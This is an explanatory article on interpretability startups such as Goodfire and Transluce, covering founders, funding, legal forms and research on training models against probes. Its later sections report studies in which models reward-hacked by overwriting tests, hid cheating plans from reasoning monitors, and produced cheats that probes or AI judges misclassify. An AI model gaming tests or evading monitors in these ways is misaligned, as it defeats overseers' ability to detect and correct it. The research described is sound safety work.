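# Founders and Chief Scientists of Interpretability Startups: Goodfire, Transluce and Their Peers

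## Who founded these organisations, and who pays for them?

Interpretability is the study of how a neural network produces its outputs, by examining its insides or by systematically explaining its behaviour. A neural network is a program that learns from examples. Engineers choose its structure, and a training procedure adjusts its internal numbers, often billions of them, until the outputs are right. Nobody sets those numbers by hand, so nobody knows in advance what they do. Since about 2022, researchers and entrepreneurs have founded small organisations to work out what they do, including Goodfire, Transluce, Leap Labs, Martian, Guide Labs, Tilde, Simplex and Decode Research. Several of them work in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations a trained network carries out.

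A neuron is a single unit of a network, and its activation is its numerical value while the network processes an input. Many neurons don't seem to track a single recognisable concept. In Inception v1, an early image-recognition network, one neuron responds to both cars and cats. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, now thinks it responds to a V shape that cars and cats share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's wider argument little more than a hunch. Because single neurons can be this hard to interpret, many researchers look for features instead. A feature is a pattern of activations that stands for one concept, often a direction across many neurons.

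One way to find features is to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers don't tell it which concepts to look for, and they label the features afterwards. To make a probe, a researcher instead picks a concept first, then trains a simple classifier on activations to detect it.

To find out whether a chatbot's activations register that a user is asking for computer code, you could collect a few hundred requests, half of them for code, run them through the model, record the activations and train the probe to tell the two halves apart. If the probe also sorts new requests correctly, the activations contain that information in a fairly simple form, though this doesn't show whether the model uses it. Goodfire's software offers a feature for much the same purpose. Contrary Research,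 which publishes company profiles for a venture capital firm, describes a feature labelled "user is requesting code or programming examples". When the feature's activation passes a threshold, a developer's software can switch the model to more detailed coding instructions.

This research is expensive, so it matters who pays for it and what they expect in return. Training a sparse autoencoder on a large model requires running the model over a great deal of text and storing its neurons' activations. Contrary Research names computing power and efficient code as the bottlenecks.

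### Goodfire

Eric Ho, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath founded Goodfire in San Francisco in June 2024. Ho and Balsam had worked together at RippleMatch, a recruiting software company that Ho started in 2016 after a frustrating job search in his last year at Yale. Contrary Research says Ho was RippleMatch's chief executive, but Work-Bench, a fund that backed both of his companies, calls him its chief technology officer in *Goodfire raises $150M Series B to advance the frontier of AI interpretability*. Balsam was RippleMatch's founding engineer and later led its platform and machine learning teams. He built AI into its products and found it hard to engineer with a model whose workings he couldn't see. Both men left in 2023, convinced by then that reducing the risks of AI was the most important problem to work on.

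Neither Ho nor Balsam was an interpretability researcher, but McGrath had co-founded the interpretability team at Google DeepMind. He left Google in March 2024 to start a company that would make interpretability useful, and joined South Park Commons, a community for technologists deciding what to work on next. He had written a document that matched much of what Ho and Balsam already believed, and the three teamed up. South Park Commons housed the company in a windowless room for months and invested in all three of Goodfire's funding rounds.

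Ho had already explained why he wanted a company and not a charity in a December 2023 article on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about existential risk. According to Contrary Research, he argued that a for-profit organisation could grow far faster than a nonprofit because it could draw on a different pool of money, and that startups working on short-term safety problems would end up in a position to tackle the long-term ones.

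He has been right so far on the first point. *Goodfire raises $7M seed* (Deng, 2024) announced the company's first round in August 2024, two months after the founding. Lightspeed Venture Partners led the round, and Menlo Ventures, South Park Commons, Work-Bench and several other funds joined. (A seed round is a startup's first sizeable sale of shares; later rounds are named by letter.) The pitch at that stage was fairly modest: tools to help software developers debug the models they build on.

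In April 2025 Menlo led a $50 million Series A in Goodfire. *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* lists Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, among the investors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable and steerable. In February 2026 B Capital led a $150 million Series B at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Salesforce Ventures, DFJ Growth and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, joined as new investors. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* does not name Anthropic among the investors in this round, but its list ends with "and others", so it is unclear whether Anthropic invested again. This appears to be Goodfire's latest round, and it brings the total raised to $207 million.

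Revenue from customers looks small by comparison, at least in the early days. In December 2024 Goodfire launched Ember, an online service that let developers find and adjust features inside open models. Its early users included the Japanese company Rakuten and two AI safety and testing groups, Apollo Research and Haize Labs. Contrary Research gives a top price of $1.90 per million tokens (a token is a short chunk of text) and a limit of 50,000 tokens a minute for each customer organisation. At that price and limit, a customer who used Ember continuously for a year would have paid about $50,000, and Goodfire would have needed a thousand such customers to match its Series A.

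Perhaps that is why the company now works more like a partner to its customers. It works with the Arc Institute, the Mayo Clinic and Microsoft, and says it takes on only a few partners who want custom models. It also now aims to go beyond debugging finished models to "intentional design", its name for using interpretability during training to choose what a model learns from its data.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. That is over four times investors' valuation of Goodfire in February. OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times about a possible purchase or partnership.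 Altman was especially interested in Cammarata's work, as The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports. Cammarata had once worked at OpenAI, and he had praised Goodfire in its 2024 seed announcement before he joined it.

The price comes from The Information's reporting. Yicai's *OpenAI据悉曾考虑以超50亿美元收购初创公司Goodfire* (2026), a short item from a Chinese financial news outlet, only repeats the figure. A sale would have been odd in that Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, would have received part of the price if it had kept its shares. On 16 November, the day Yicai ran its item, OpenAI announced a different arrangement. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Goodfire, Transluce, Apollo Research and the evaluator METR as the first outside groups to examine its models and safeguards from within the company.

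### Transluce

Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann launched Transluce in 2024 as a nonprofit. Steinhardt, the chief executive, runs an AI safety research group at the University of California, Berkeley. He and Amodei, whose company invested in Goodfire, both helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that set much of the field's early agenda. Steinhardt also helped design MMLU, for years the most common test of what language models know. Schwettmann, the chief scientist, came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

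Their reasoning about money conflicts with Ho's. Manifund's *Transluce*, a fundraising page on a site where donors back charitable projects, argues that donations subsidise public service work, so that Transluce can put the public interest first "even when commercial incentives diverge". Donations also help it hire senior engineers and researchers and make longer-term bets. The wording suggests that Transluce expects some commercial income too, and wants donations so that it never has to depend on that income.

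I think the two arguments are compatible. Ho's is about how fast an organisation can grow, and Transluce's is about what it will do when the paying customer wants one thing and the public needs another.

Steinhardt's Manifund account shows five gifts to Transluce totalling $40,250, four of $10,000 and one of $250. That would not pay one senior AI engineer for long, so most of Transluce's budget must come from elsewhere.

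### The six smaller groups

Tilde comes closest to being a direct competitor of Goodfire. It was also founded in 2024, and Contrary Research puts its funding at $8 million from Khosla Ventures, about the size of Goodfire's seed round. A week before Goodfire launched Ember, Tilde released its own software for steering models with sparse autoencoders. Goodfire then moved to bigger models and scientific uses, while Tilde turned to infrastructure that makes interpretability cheaper, which seems a sensible choice for the company with less money.

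Jessica Rumbelow founded Leap Labs in 2023. Earlier that year, she and Matthew Watkins had drawn wide attention for their work on "glitch tokens", odd strings of text that made OpenAI's language models behave erratically. They did the work in a training programme for AI safety researchers, outside any large laboratory.

Martian's founders, Shriyash Upadhyay and Etan Ginsberg, were AI researchers at the University of Pennsylvania. Their company sells software that decides which AI model should answer each request, so its customers don't need to care about interpretability.

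Julius Adebayo, who founded Guide Labs with Aya Abdelsalam Ismail, took his doctorate at MIT and made his name partly as a critic of interpretability. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), he and his colleagues tested popular methods that highlight the parts of an image behind a network's decision. When they scrambled the network's learned numbers, some of the methods still produced much the same picture, which meant those pictures explained little about what the network had learned. Given that result, it isn't surprising that Adebayo went on to try building models that are interpretable from the start.

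Adam Shai, a neuroscientist, and Paul Riechers, a theoretical physicist, founded Simplex. Decode Research grew out of tools built by Johnny Lin and Joseph Bloom. Lin, a former Apple engineer, built Neuronpedia, a public website for looking up features, and Bloom wrote widely used software for training sparse autoencoders. Bloom has since moved to the British government's AI Security Institute.

An empty cell in this table does not mean that an organisation has no money or no legal form.

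| Organisation | Leaders | Origin | Legal form | Money raised | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire | Eric Ho, Dan Balsam, Tom McGrath | RippleMatch (Ho, Balsam); Google DeepMind (McGrath) | Public benefit corporation | $207 million | Venture funds, Anthropic, customers |
| Transluce | Jacob Steinhardt, Sarah Schwettmann | UC Berkeley; MIT | Nonprofit, 501(c)(3) | $40,250 through Manifund, plus other income | Donors, probably some customers |
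| Leap Labs | Jessica Rumbelow | AI safety training programme | Company | | |
| Martian | Shriyash Upadhyay, Etan Ginsberg | University of Pennsylvania | Company | | Customers, among others |
| Guide Labs | Julius Adebayo, Aya Abdelsalam Ismail | MIT (Adebayo) | Company | | |
| Tilde | | | Company | $8 million | Khosla Ventures |
| Simplex | Adam Shai, Paul Riechers | Neuroscience; theoretical physics | | | |
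| Decode Research | Johnny Lin (Joseph Bloom has left) | Apple (Lin); independent research (Bloom) | | | |

### What the legal forms require

Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a stated public purpose. Under the law of Delaware, where most venture-backed American companies incorporate, the directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit in the charter. The law doesn't specify how much weight each should get, so directors have wide discretion. If they are informed and have no personal stake in a decision, a court will generally uphold it unless no sensible person could have made it.

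Enforcement is weak too. Goodfire must report to its shareholders on the public benefit at least every two years, but it does not have to publish the report. Only shareholders can sue over the balancing, and they must normally own at least 2% of the shares together.

The charter's effect also depends a good deal on how it words the company's purpose. Deng's announcement described Goodfire as "dedicated to advancing humanity's understanding of advanced AI systems". Goodfire's *About Us* mentions designing superintelligent AI as well as understanding it. If the charter is nearly as broad as these statements, it would permit almost any interpretability work for almost any customer.

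Directors of an ordinary company don't have to balance a public purpose against shareholders' interests. They can still spend money on safety research, and courts give them wide latitude as long as they can connect it to the company's long-term value. But they aren't obliged to keep funding it when that connection weakens.

Transluce's legal form restricts its leaders more. It is a 501(c)(3), named after the section of the American tax code that exempts charities, and must serve charitable, educational, scientific or similar purposes. It has no shareholders and may not pass its surplus to insiders, though it can pay reasonable salaries. It may not campaign for political candidates and can lobby only to a limited extent. It must also file a public yearly return showing its income, spending and the pay of its top people. In exchange, it pays no tax on most of its income, and donors can deduct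 their gifts.

A charity of this kind can still choose its own research topics and decide what to publish. It can sell services that further its mission and take money from the AI companies it studies, and its public tax return need not name its donors. The tax code stops Steinhardt and Schwettmann from getting rich by selling Transluce, but it does not make Transluce independent of the AI industry, so the lab needs its own independence policy.

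The legal forms differ most clearly when someone offers to buy the organisation. Once the directors of an ordinary Delaware company decide to sell it for cash, they must get the best price they reasonably can. If Delaware law applies to Goodfire, its directors could reject a high bid from OpenAI because they judged that a sale would harm the company's public purpose. They could also accept the bid if they had weighed that purpose and the shareholders approved. Nobody can buy Transluce in that sense, since it has no shares. It could transfer its technology to a company at a fair price, but the money would have to stay in charitable use.

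## What does Goodfire want interpretability for, and is it safe to train on?

Ho wants engineers to be able to debug a neural network much as they debug ordinary software, by tracing bad behaviour to parts of the model and sets of training data, then repairing the fault directly. His July 2025 essay for Goodfire, *On Optimism for Interpretability*, gives the example of an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's expert testers felt before the release that something was off, but they couldn't link it to any change inside the model. Ho argues that with better tools they might have found the cause.

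Ho thinks this is achievable partly because researchers can read every number in a network and rerun any experiment, which biologists can't do with a living cell. He also saw a lot of room for progress because he guessed that fewer than 150 people in the world worked on interpretability full time. The first reason is a good one, but complete access to a network doesn't guarantee that a short explanation of it exists. Ho admits that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour researchers will be able to explain.

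McGrath set out two aims in Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* in February 2026. The first is to guide AI models to share human values, and the second is to learn from models that have picked up things people don't know. He had tried the second at DeepMind, where he and his colleagues extracted unfamiliar ideas from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters, who then did better on puzzles that used those ideas.

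Balsam's team at Goodfire worked with the company Prima Mente to examine a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease. The team found that the model's predictions were based on the length of loose DNA fragments, according to *Don't Fight Backprop*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with Balsam and McGrath. The finding gives Alzheimer's researchers something new to investigate, but it is a long way from a diagnostic test.

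This scientific work does not change the model. Guiding a model means intervening in its training, and most of the controversy about Goodfire concerns these interventions.

### Choosing what a model learns

AI companies currently train a model, test it, adjust the data and train again. McGrath would rather see what the model is about to learn from each piece of data, and decide whether to allow it. In his example, a model trained on many texts of simple maths written in the voice of a pirate gets better at maths, but also learns to talk like a pirate all the time.

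To separate the two lessons, Goodfire gives each feature i in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary a score:

sᵢ = (1/T) Σₜ fᵢ(t) · ⟨dᵢ, gₜ⟩

T is the number of tokens in the text, fᵢ(t) is the feature's activation at token t, and dᵢ is the feature's direction. The training loss measures how badly the model predicts the text. Its gradient gₜ points in the direction in which a small change to the activations at token t would raise the loss fastest. The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is positive when two directions point roughly the same way, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when they point roughly opposite ways.

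Training pushes the loss down, so a negative score means this text would tend to strengthen the feature. Suppose a pirate feature activates at 2 on the word "arr", where the inner product is −0.3, and at 0 on the next word. The two words contribute −0.6 and 0, so the score is their average, −0.3. More pirate talk would have helped the model predict the text, so training will push the model toward it.

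The result is a list of labelled changes that the text would cause. In McGrath's example, the list includes pirate speech, maths, "encouraging and positive language" and phrases that begin with "So". A language model with written instructions could read the list and accept the maths while rejecting the pirate speech. McGrath calls the scoring "somewhat hacky", and it misses some changes. A feature with zero activation throughout the text always scores zero, so the list can't include a concept that the model doesn't yet use there. It also can't include anything missing from the dictionary.

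Keeping a model from learning pirate talk is harder than detecting it. Subtracting the pirate direction from the gradient stops that update from moving the model in that direction, but the model can still learn pirate talk because training still rewards it and many parts of the network can produce it. If you block the direction halfway through the network, the later layers learn to produce pirate talk instead.

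McGrath calls this "fighting backprop", after backpropagation, the procedure that calculates how each number in a network should change to lower the loss. He would rather change what the data encourages the model to learn. One existing technique of this kind, inoculation prompting, addresses reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task. During training, developers tell the model that exploiting flaws is fine. Doing so then counts as following instructions, so the model is less likely to pick up a general habit of ignoring them.

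McGrath says some algorithms can select from the list of features in a similar way. In early 2026 he was withholding details, partly for commercial reasons and partly so that Goodfire could back away from the techniques if they proved dangerous. This policy is defensible, but it prevents outsiders from checking the most ambitious part of the plan.

### Using a probe as the reward

Goodfire's main published test is simpler and doesn't use the list of features. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce hallucinations, the false statements that language models make up. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many responses and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely.

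They started with Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google, and a set of about 20,000 questions that need long factual answers. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, searched the web and marked which of Gemma's claims were false. The researchers then trained one probe on Gemma's activations to locate each factual claim and another to estimate whether it was false. When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma must keep, retract or correct it. Two more probes score the retractions and corrections, and those scores supply most of the reward.

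The reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the same text, rather than those of the model in training. Computing the reward with probes for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search instead would have cost about $344,000.

The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original Gemma without the probes. Training Gemma to make fewer false claims accounts for only 10 percentage points of that reduction. Another 35 points come from inserting corrections while Gemma is still writing, which makes the rest of the answer more accurate, and 13 come from the corrections themselves. The 58% also depends on generating 32 possible corrections each time and using the probes to pick the best. An untrained Gemma with the same monitor and inserted corrections produced roughly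 31% fewer hallucinations, so more than half of the reduction needs no reinforcement learning.

Gemma made about 63 checkable claims per answer both before and after training, so the improvement didn't come from saying less. Its scores on standard tests barely changed, apart from a two-point drop on MMLU.

To find out whether training had spoiled the reward probes, Prasad and colleagues picked the best of 32 corrections twice, once with the frozen copy's activations and once with the trained model's. The success rates were essentially the same. This is encouraging, but it comes from a single training run and shows only that the probes still rank corrections well. The probe that flags false claims faced a weaker test, since training never rewarded Gemma for getting past it. With corrections inserted, that probe and the one that locates claims caught 56% of the trained model's hallucinations,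 and 85% of the claims they flagged were false.

Gemini also graded both the training examples and the final results, so any consistent mistake it made would make the method look better than it is. The researchers checked many of its labels by hand, which reduces this risk. They also found that repeated corrections occasionally made an answer incoherent.

### Does the model learn to evade the probe?

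The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls training on interpretability "the most forbidden technique". If you penalise a model whenever a detector finds bad thoughts, the model may learn to have the same thoughts in a form the detector misses, and still misbehave. Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, reminded McGrath that OpenAI researchers ran into this when they penalised a model whenever its written reasoning showed a plan to cheat. Cheating fell at first, then came back without the plans appearing in the reasoning.

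McGrath agrees that some versions are hopeless. The worst is to backpropagate through the probe, because the gradient then specifies exactly how to shift the model's activations to evade it. Goodfire's frozen copy prevents this. The reward depends only on the text, so the model gains nothing by rearranging its own activations. To fool the probe, it would have to learn what wording works from a single number per correction. McGrath thinks it was easier for Gemma to get its facts right. When his team trained for too long, Gemma became incoherent before it learned to fool the probe.

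Later experiments suggest that fooling a probe with text is easier than this implies. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on programming problems where it could cheat by overwriting the tests. They penalised it whenever a probe or an AI judge detected cheating, but most runs still ended in cheating. When trained against the probe, the model first produced cheats that the probe misclassified from the start. Its activations also shifted, but only after cheating had become common. A frozen copy would remove the reward for shifting activations, but not for producing cheats that the probe already misclassifies.

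The same researchers then simulated monitors that made mistakes at random. Even one that was right only 70% of the time did at least as well as the real monitors. With a simulated monitor that was right 90% of the time, an honest attempt earned a higher expected reward (about 1.25) than cheating (0.8). But a real monitor's mistakes follow a pattern, so the model can find the kind of cheating that the monitor misses. Against the AI judge, the model used fairly crude tricks, such as printing labelled test results to make the cheat look legitimate.

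Wong and colleagues also report results that are encouraging for Goodfire. They used what they had learned to design better monitors for two other tasks, one of which rewarded the model for packing biographies with facts, true or not. Some of these monitors brought reward hacking back to its level before training. *The Obfuscation Atlas*, from the research group FAR.AI, likewise found that training against a deception detector can produce either an honest model or one that conceals its deception. McGrath concludes from the paper that the probe has to be good and that nobody should backpropagate through it.

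In theory, using a probe only in the reward should be fairly safe. One reply to *No, detached linear probes won't save us*, a sceptical LessWrong post, points out that such a reward encourages actions that don't set off the probe but creates no incentive to disguise the activations behind a given action. Wong and colleagues saw the activations shift anyway, so the argument must be incomplete.

Another remedy is to keep retraining the probe as the model changes. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that this improved models' behaviour and left the target property easy to read from their activations. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), training reduced how often a model looked at a forbidden file. The original probe sometimes became less reliable, but a newly fitted one scored 0.97 to 0.98 out of 1 at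 every checkpoint, so the information was still in the activations. Fitting a new probe, however, requires fresh, correctly labelled examples.

That isn't a serious obstacle for hallucinations, since Gemini can look up the facts, but whether a model is being deceptive can't be checked that way. Balsam told The Cognitive Revolution that he wouldn't use these techniques today to make a model less deceptive, and that there may be some purposes nobody should ever use them for. McGrath said the techniques don't belong in the training of the most advanced models yet.

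In *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, a LessWrong discussion, one commenter thought that selecting lessons from a list of features might escape the usual problem, since it doesn't penalise a detected thought. Another answered that this would help only if Goodfire could interpret every part of the gradient correctly, and that the pressure would otherwise move into the parts nobody understands. This seems right as far as it goes, and McGrath's pirate example shows how it could happen. A third commenter was more hopeful about the general idea, because human compassion seems to depend on rewards triggered by beliefs, such as the belief that a distant friend is suffering, and people don't usually unlearn it.

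McGrath's other reply is that developers could keep some tools out of training. They would use tools that need little compute, such as sparse autoencoders, while a model learns, and save slower, more thorough ones for a final examination. Those might include AI agents that investigate the model at length. He describes this as hypothetical and concedes that the most successful tools so far rely on the same assumption about how networks represent concepts. If training hid something from one of them, the others might miss it too.

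### Can researchers read neurons directly?

The shared assumption involves superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across many of them. Cammarata thinks researchers misread the classic evidence for it. If he is right, researchers could check a network by studying its neurons directly, without relying on a sparse autoencoder to have untangled it correctly.

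In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata retrained Inception v1 with a more modern architecture but the same size and training data. He and his colleagues could interpret almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer, but he finds 99 to 100% of those in the new version easy to interpret. He attributes the earlier difficulty to design flaws and weak tools.

For Qwen3-32B, a language model, Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate cases and estimates that about 90% of these have one main job. Around 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons by its most generous measure. Some of the difference comes from better tools and newer models, but some must come from what he counts as one job. One neuron began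 by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He sees this as a single concept branching out. He says the percentages depend on where you draw such lines and that the audits were preliminary.

In Goodfire's follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran tests that depend less on subjective judgments about what counts as one concept. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a newer Qwen model, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron they studied. From the description alone, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. This accuracy is less impressive than it sounds because the comparison was with random text, so a description that got only the topic right would often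 pass.

A harder test switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage the researchers thought could be repaired. They accept that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

Anthropic's researchers reached a similar view independently of Goodfire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, summarise an earlier finding that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. They then used neurons to detect harmful text, but the neurons usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Their other result is more relevant to intentional design. Most of the methods they tested for training models to forget hazardous knowledge seemed to hide it instead of removing it, and the neurons helped show how.

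Cammarata's critics mostly object that his conclusions go beyond his evidence. Potts says the essay doesn't make the underlying problems any easier, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*. But Potts has also defended interpretability research against people who dismiss it, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), a paper for a meeting that Goodfire and Anthropic organised.

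Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a theoretical AI safety group, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that Cammarata gives the public an unrealistic picture. His figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be roughly right, because they measure different things. Researchers could name nearly every part of a model and still be unable to explain why it behaves as it does.

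### How much of the business depends on this?

Goodfire helps organisations understand their models, adapt open ones to their needs and monitor them in use, through custom deals that start in the seven figures. It also offers Silico, which The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* describes as a machine learning research agent that costs $1,000 a month. In early 2026 Balsam said that much of the company's work on adapting models still used traditional training methods, and that he hoped to replace them with intentional design over time.

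*themanxloiner's shortform* on LessWrong asked whether Goodfire's $150 million funding round was a big deal. One commenter said the company's "whole value proposition" was to measure misalignment and then train against the measurement. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind and co-wrote the reward hacking study with Wong, thought this was just one of several directions and not crucial to Goodfire's profits. McGrath replied that Nanda was correct.

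The critic wasn't convinced, because Goodfire's marketing featured the idea prominently and people who had worked with the company had said it mattered a great deal to the sales pitch. Nanda answered that he had seen no work with a real customer that was about training on interpretability. Balsam's account fits both views fairly well, since intentional design seems to matter more to what Goodfire hopes to sell than to what it was selling then.

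Commenters also worried about who would use the techniques. McGrath wrote that he would endorse them for a frontier training run only if someone found a strong solution for keeping training and testing separate. He also promised that Goodfire wouldn't work on self-improving superintelligence. Elsewhere in themanxloiner's thread, he argued that the leading AI companies would make terrible customers, because there are so few of them that each could demand exclusive rights, and because they would have a strong incentive to learn the method and then cut Goodfire out. He still didn't rule out selling to them, because Goodfire might want to offer them monitoring tools, and because a method that aligned AI would be useless if nobody applied it to the models that mattered.

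The critic was also concerned that Goodfire had asked employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, some of them secret. McGrath said that its default paperwork no longer included such terms and accepted that the issue might lose him some trust. The critic expected a leading AI company to eventually buy Goodfire instead of becoming its customer, and within months OpenAI was considering buying it. If the sale had gone through, OpenAI's leaders would have decided whether to keep McGrath's condition about frontier training.

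## Why is Transluce a nonprofit, and how independent can it be?

In the open letter that introduced Transluce in October 2024, Steinhardt and Schwettmann argued that AI companies shouldn't be the main judges of whether their own models are safe, because the companies make money by releasing them. They thought outsiders needed their own tools, and wanted these to be open, so that anyone could check them, and scalable, so that they could keep up with systems too large for people to examine by hand.

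Transluce planned to start with open-weight models, which anyone can download, so that other researchers could repeat its analyses and find mistakes. Once its tools had passed that scrutiny, it would work with AI companies and governments to bring their private assessments up to the same standard as public ones.

A nonprofit has less to lose than a company by giving away its best work. A company could publish its tools too, but its investors would eventually want it to have something to sell. McGrath withheld the details of some of Goodfire's methods partly for commercial reasons.

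But openness has a drawback, which a LessWrong commenter pointed out in response to the founders' letter. If anyone can run a safety test, an AI company can keep adjusting its model until it passes, and nobody else will know how many attempts that took. An evaluator who ran the test as a service could at least count the attempts. The letter doesn't address this problem. Publishing the method but keeping the specific test questions private would partly solve it.

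### Why Steinhardt expects surprises

In *More Is Different for AI*, a series from early 2022 on his blog, Bounded Regret, Steinhardt explained why he thought AI would need this much monitoring. He argued that making a system bigger can lead to qualitatively new behavior. A little uranium does nothing dramatic, but enough of it packed closely together starts a chain reaction. Similarly, GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had specifically trained it to do so and its smaller predecessor barely could. If this keeps happening, a safety case based on today's models could miss the most important risks of the next ones.

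In *Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization* (2023), Steinhardt offered two rules for guessing which abilities will appear. An ability that would lower the training loss will probably emerge eventually, even if current models show little sign of it. And as models grow, complicated strategies tend to replace simple ones. For example, if training rewards answers that people rate highly, a weak model can earn high ratings only by being helpful, but a model that understands its raters could also earn them by saying what the raters want to hear. He therefore expected deception to become a problem before anyone had seen much of it.

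Other researchers doubt that the jumps are as sudden as they look. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), by Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, argues that many of them result from how researchers score the models. If a model gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. As p rises smoothly from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the share of correct answers goes from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. This is a good reason to doubt that abilities appear suddenly, but it is less reassuring about safety, since someone has to be measuring the right thing in advance to anticipate the change.

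Steinhardt also tested how well people could predict AI progress. In 2021 he had professional forecasters predict scores on four AI benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of competition problems he had helped create, of which the best model then solved about 7%. The forecasters' central estimate was 12.7% by June 2022 and about 52% by June 2025, and Steinhardt found the second figure surprisingly high. At the end of June 2022 Google announced Minerva, which scored 50.3%, close to what the forecasters had expected for 2025.

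They had also underestimated progress on MMLU by about ten points and on video recognition by about two. They overestimated progress only on a test of whether image classifiers can withstand tiny, deliberately misleading changes to a picture, predicting 70.4% when the best result was 66.6%. Steinhardt concluded that capabilities were improving faster than expected and reliability more slowly, which is a bad combination for safety. Four benchmarks over one year are weak evidence for a general pattern, although the forecasters underestimated progress on MATH by a very large margin.

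In a more speculative forecast, his 2023 post *What Will GPT-2030 Look Like?*, he estimated that the developer of a leading model in 2030 would have enough computing power to run copies of it for the equivalent of 1.8 million years of human work, with a range of 0.4 to 10 million. People could not read that much output, so if he is even roughly right, AI will have to do most of the inspecting.

### How can AI explain a neuron?

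Schwettmann had already been working on this at MIT. MILAN, an early system she helped build, took the images that activated a neuron most strongly and generated a phrase describing what they had in common. But images have many things in common. A neuron that responds to pictures of dogs on lawns may be detecting the dogs or the grass.

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024), by Tamar Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, presents MAIA, a system that runs experiments to find out what a neuron responds to. A language model that can also process images proposes a description, then writes code to test it. It might generate a picture of a dog indoors, or remove the dog from a picture of one on a lawn. It measures the neuron's activation each time. If the results don't fit the description, it revises the description and runs another experiment.

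To grade the descriptions, the researchers built artificial neurons whose correct descriptions they knew, such as one that responds to a dog only under a certain condition. Human judges compared pairs of descriptions and picked the one that better matched the correct one. They preferred MAIA's descriptions to MILAN's 73% of the time and to those of human experts 53% of the time. The experts probably still had an edge over MAIA, because the judges preferred their descriptions to MILAN's 83% of the time. MAIA was also prone to confirming its first guess.

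Running a long series of experiments on every neuron in a language model would be expensive. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, has about 459,000 of them. For *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), one of Transluce's first projects, Dami Choi and colleagues used a cheaper loop:

1. Run a large collection of text through the model and save the passages that activate the neuron most strongly.
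2. Show some of those passages to an explainer, a language model that proposes several descriptions of what the neuron detects.
3. Give each description to a simulator, another language model, which has to predict the neuron's activation on every token of other passages.
4. Score each description by how well the predictions match the real activations, and keep the best.
5. Train the explainer on winning descriptions, so that its next proposals are better.

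The score is a correlation:

r = Σₜ (aₜ − ā)(pₜ − p̄) / √[Σₜ (aₜ − ā)² · Σₜ (pₜ − p̄)²]

Here aₜ is the real activation at token t, pₜ is the predicted one, and ā and p̄ are their averages. Suppose a neuron's activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 4 and 0. If a description leads the simulator to predict 0, 1, 3 and 0, it scores about 0.94. If the simulator predicts 0, 4, 0 and 0, the score is −0.33, because the description picked out the wrong token.

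The scoring method came from the 2023 OpenAI project that Cammarata started. Choi and colleagues trained small open models to explain and simulate neurons, which made it affordable to describe every neuron in Llama. They published the descriptions and the models that produced them.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), by Jing Huang, Potts and colleagues, found high error rates even among OpenAI's highest-scoring descriptions, and little evidence that the neurons affected the model's behaviour in the ways the descriptions implied. The criticism applied to an earlier set of descriptions, but Transluce's score has the same limitation, because it measures only how well a description predicts activations.

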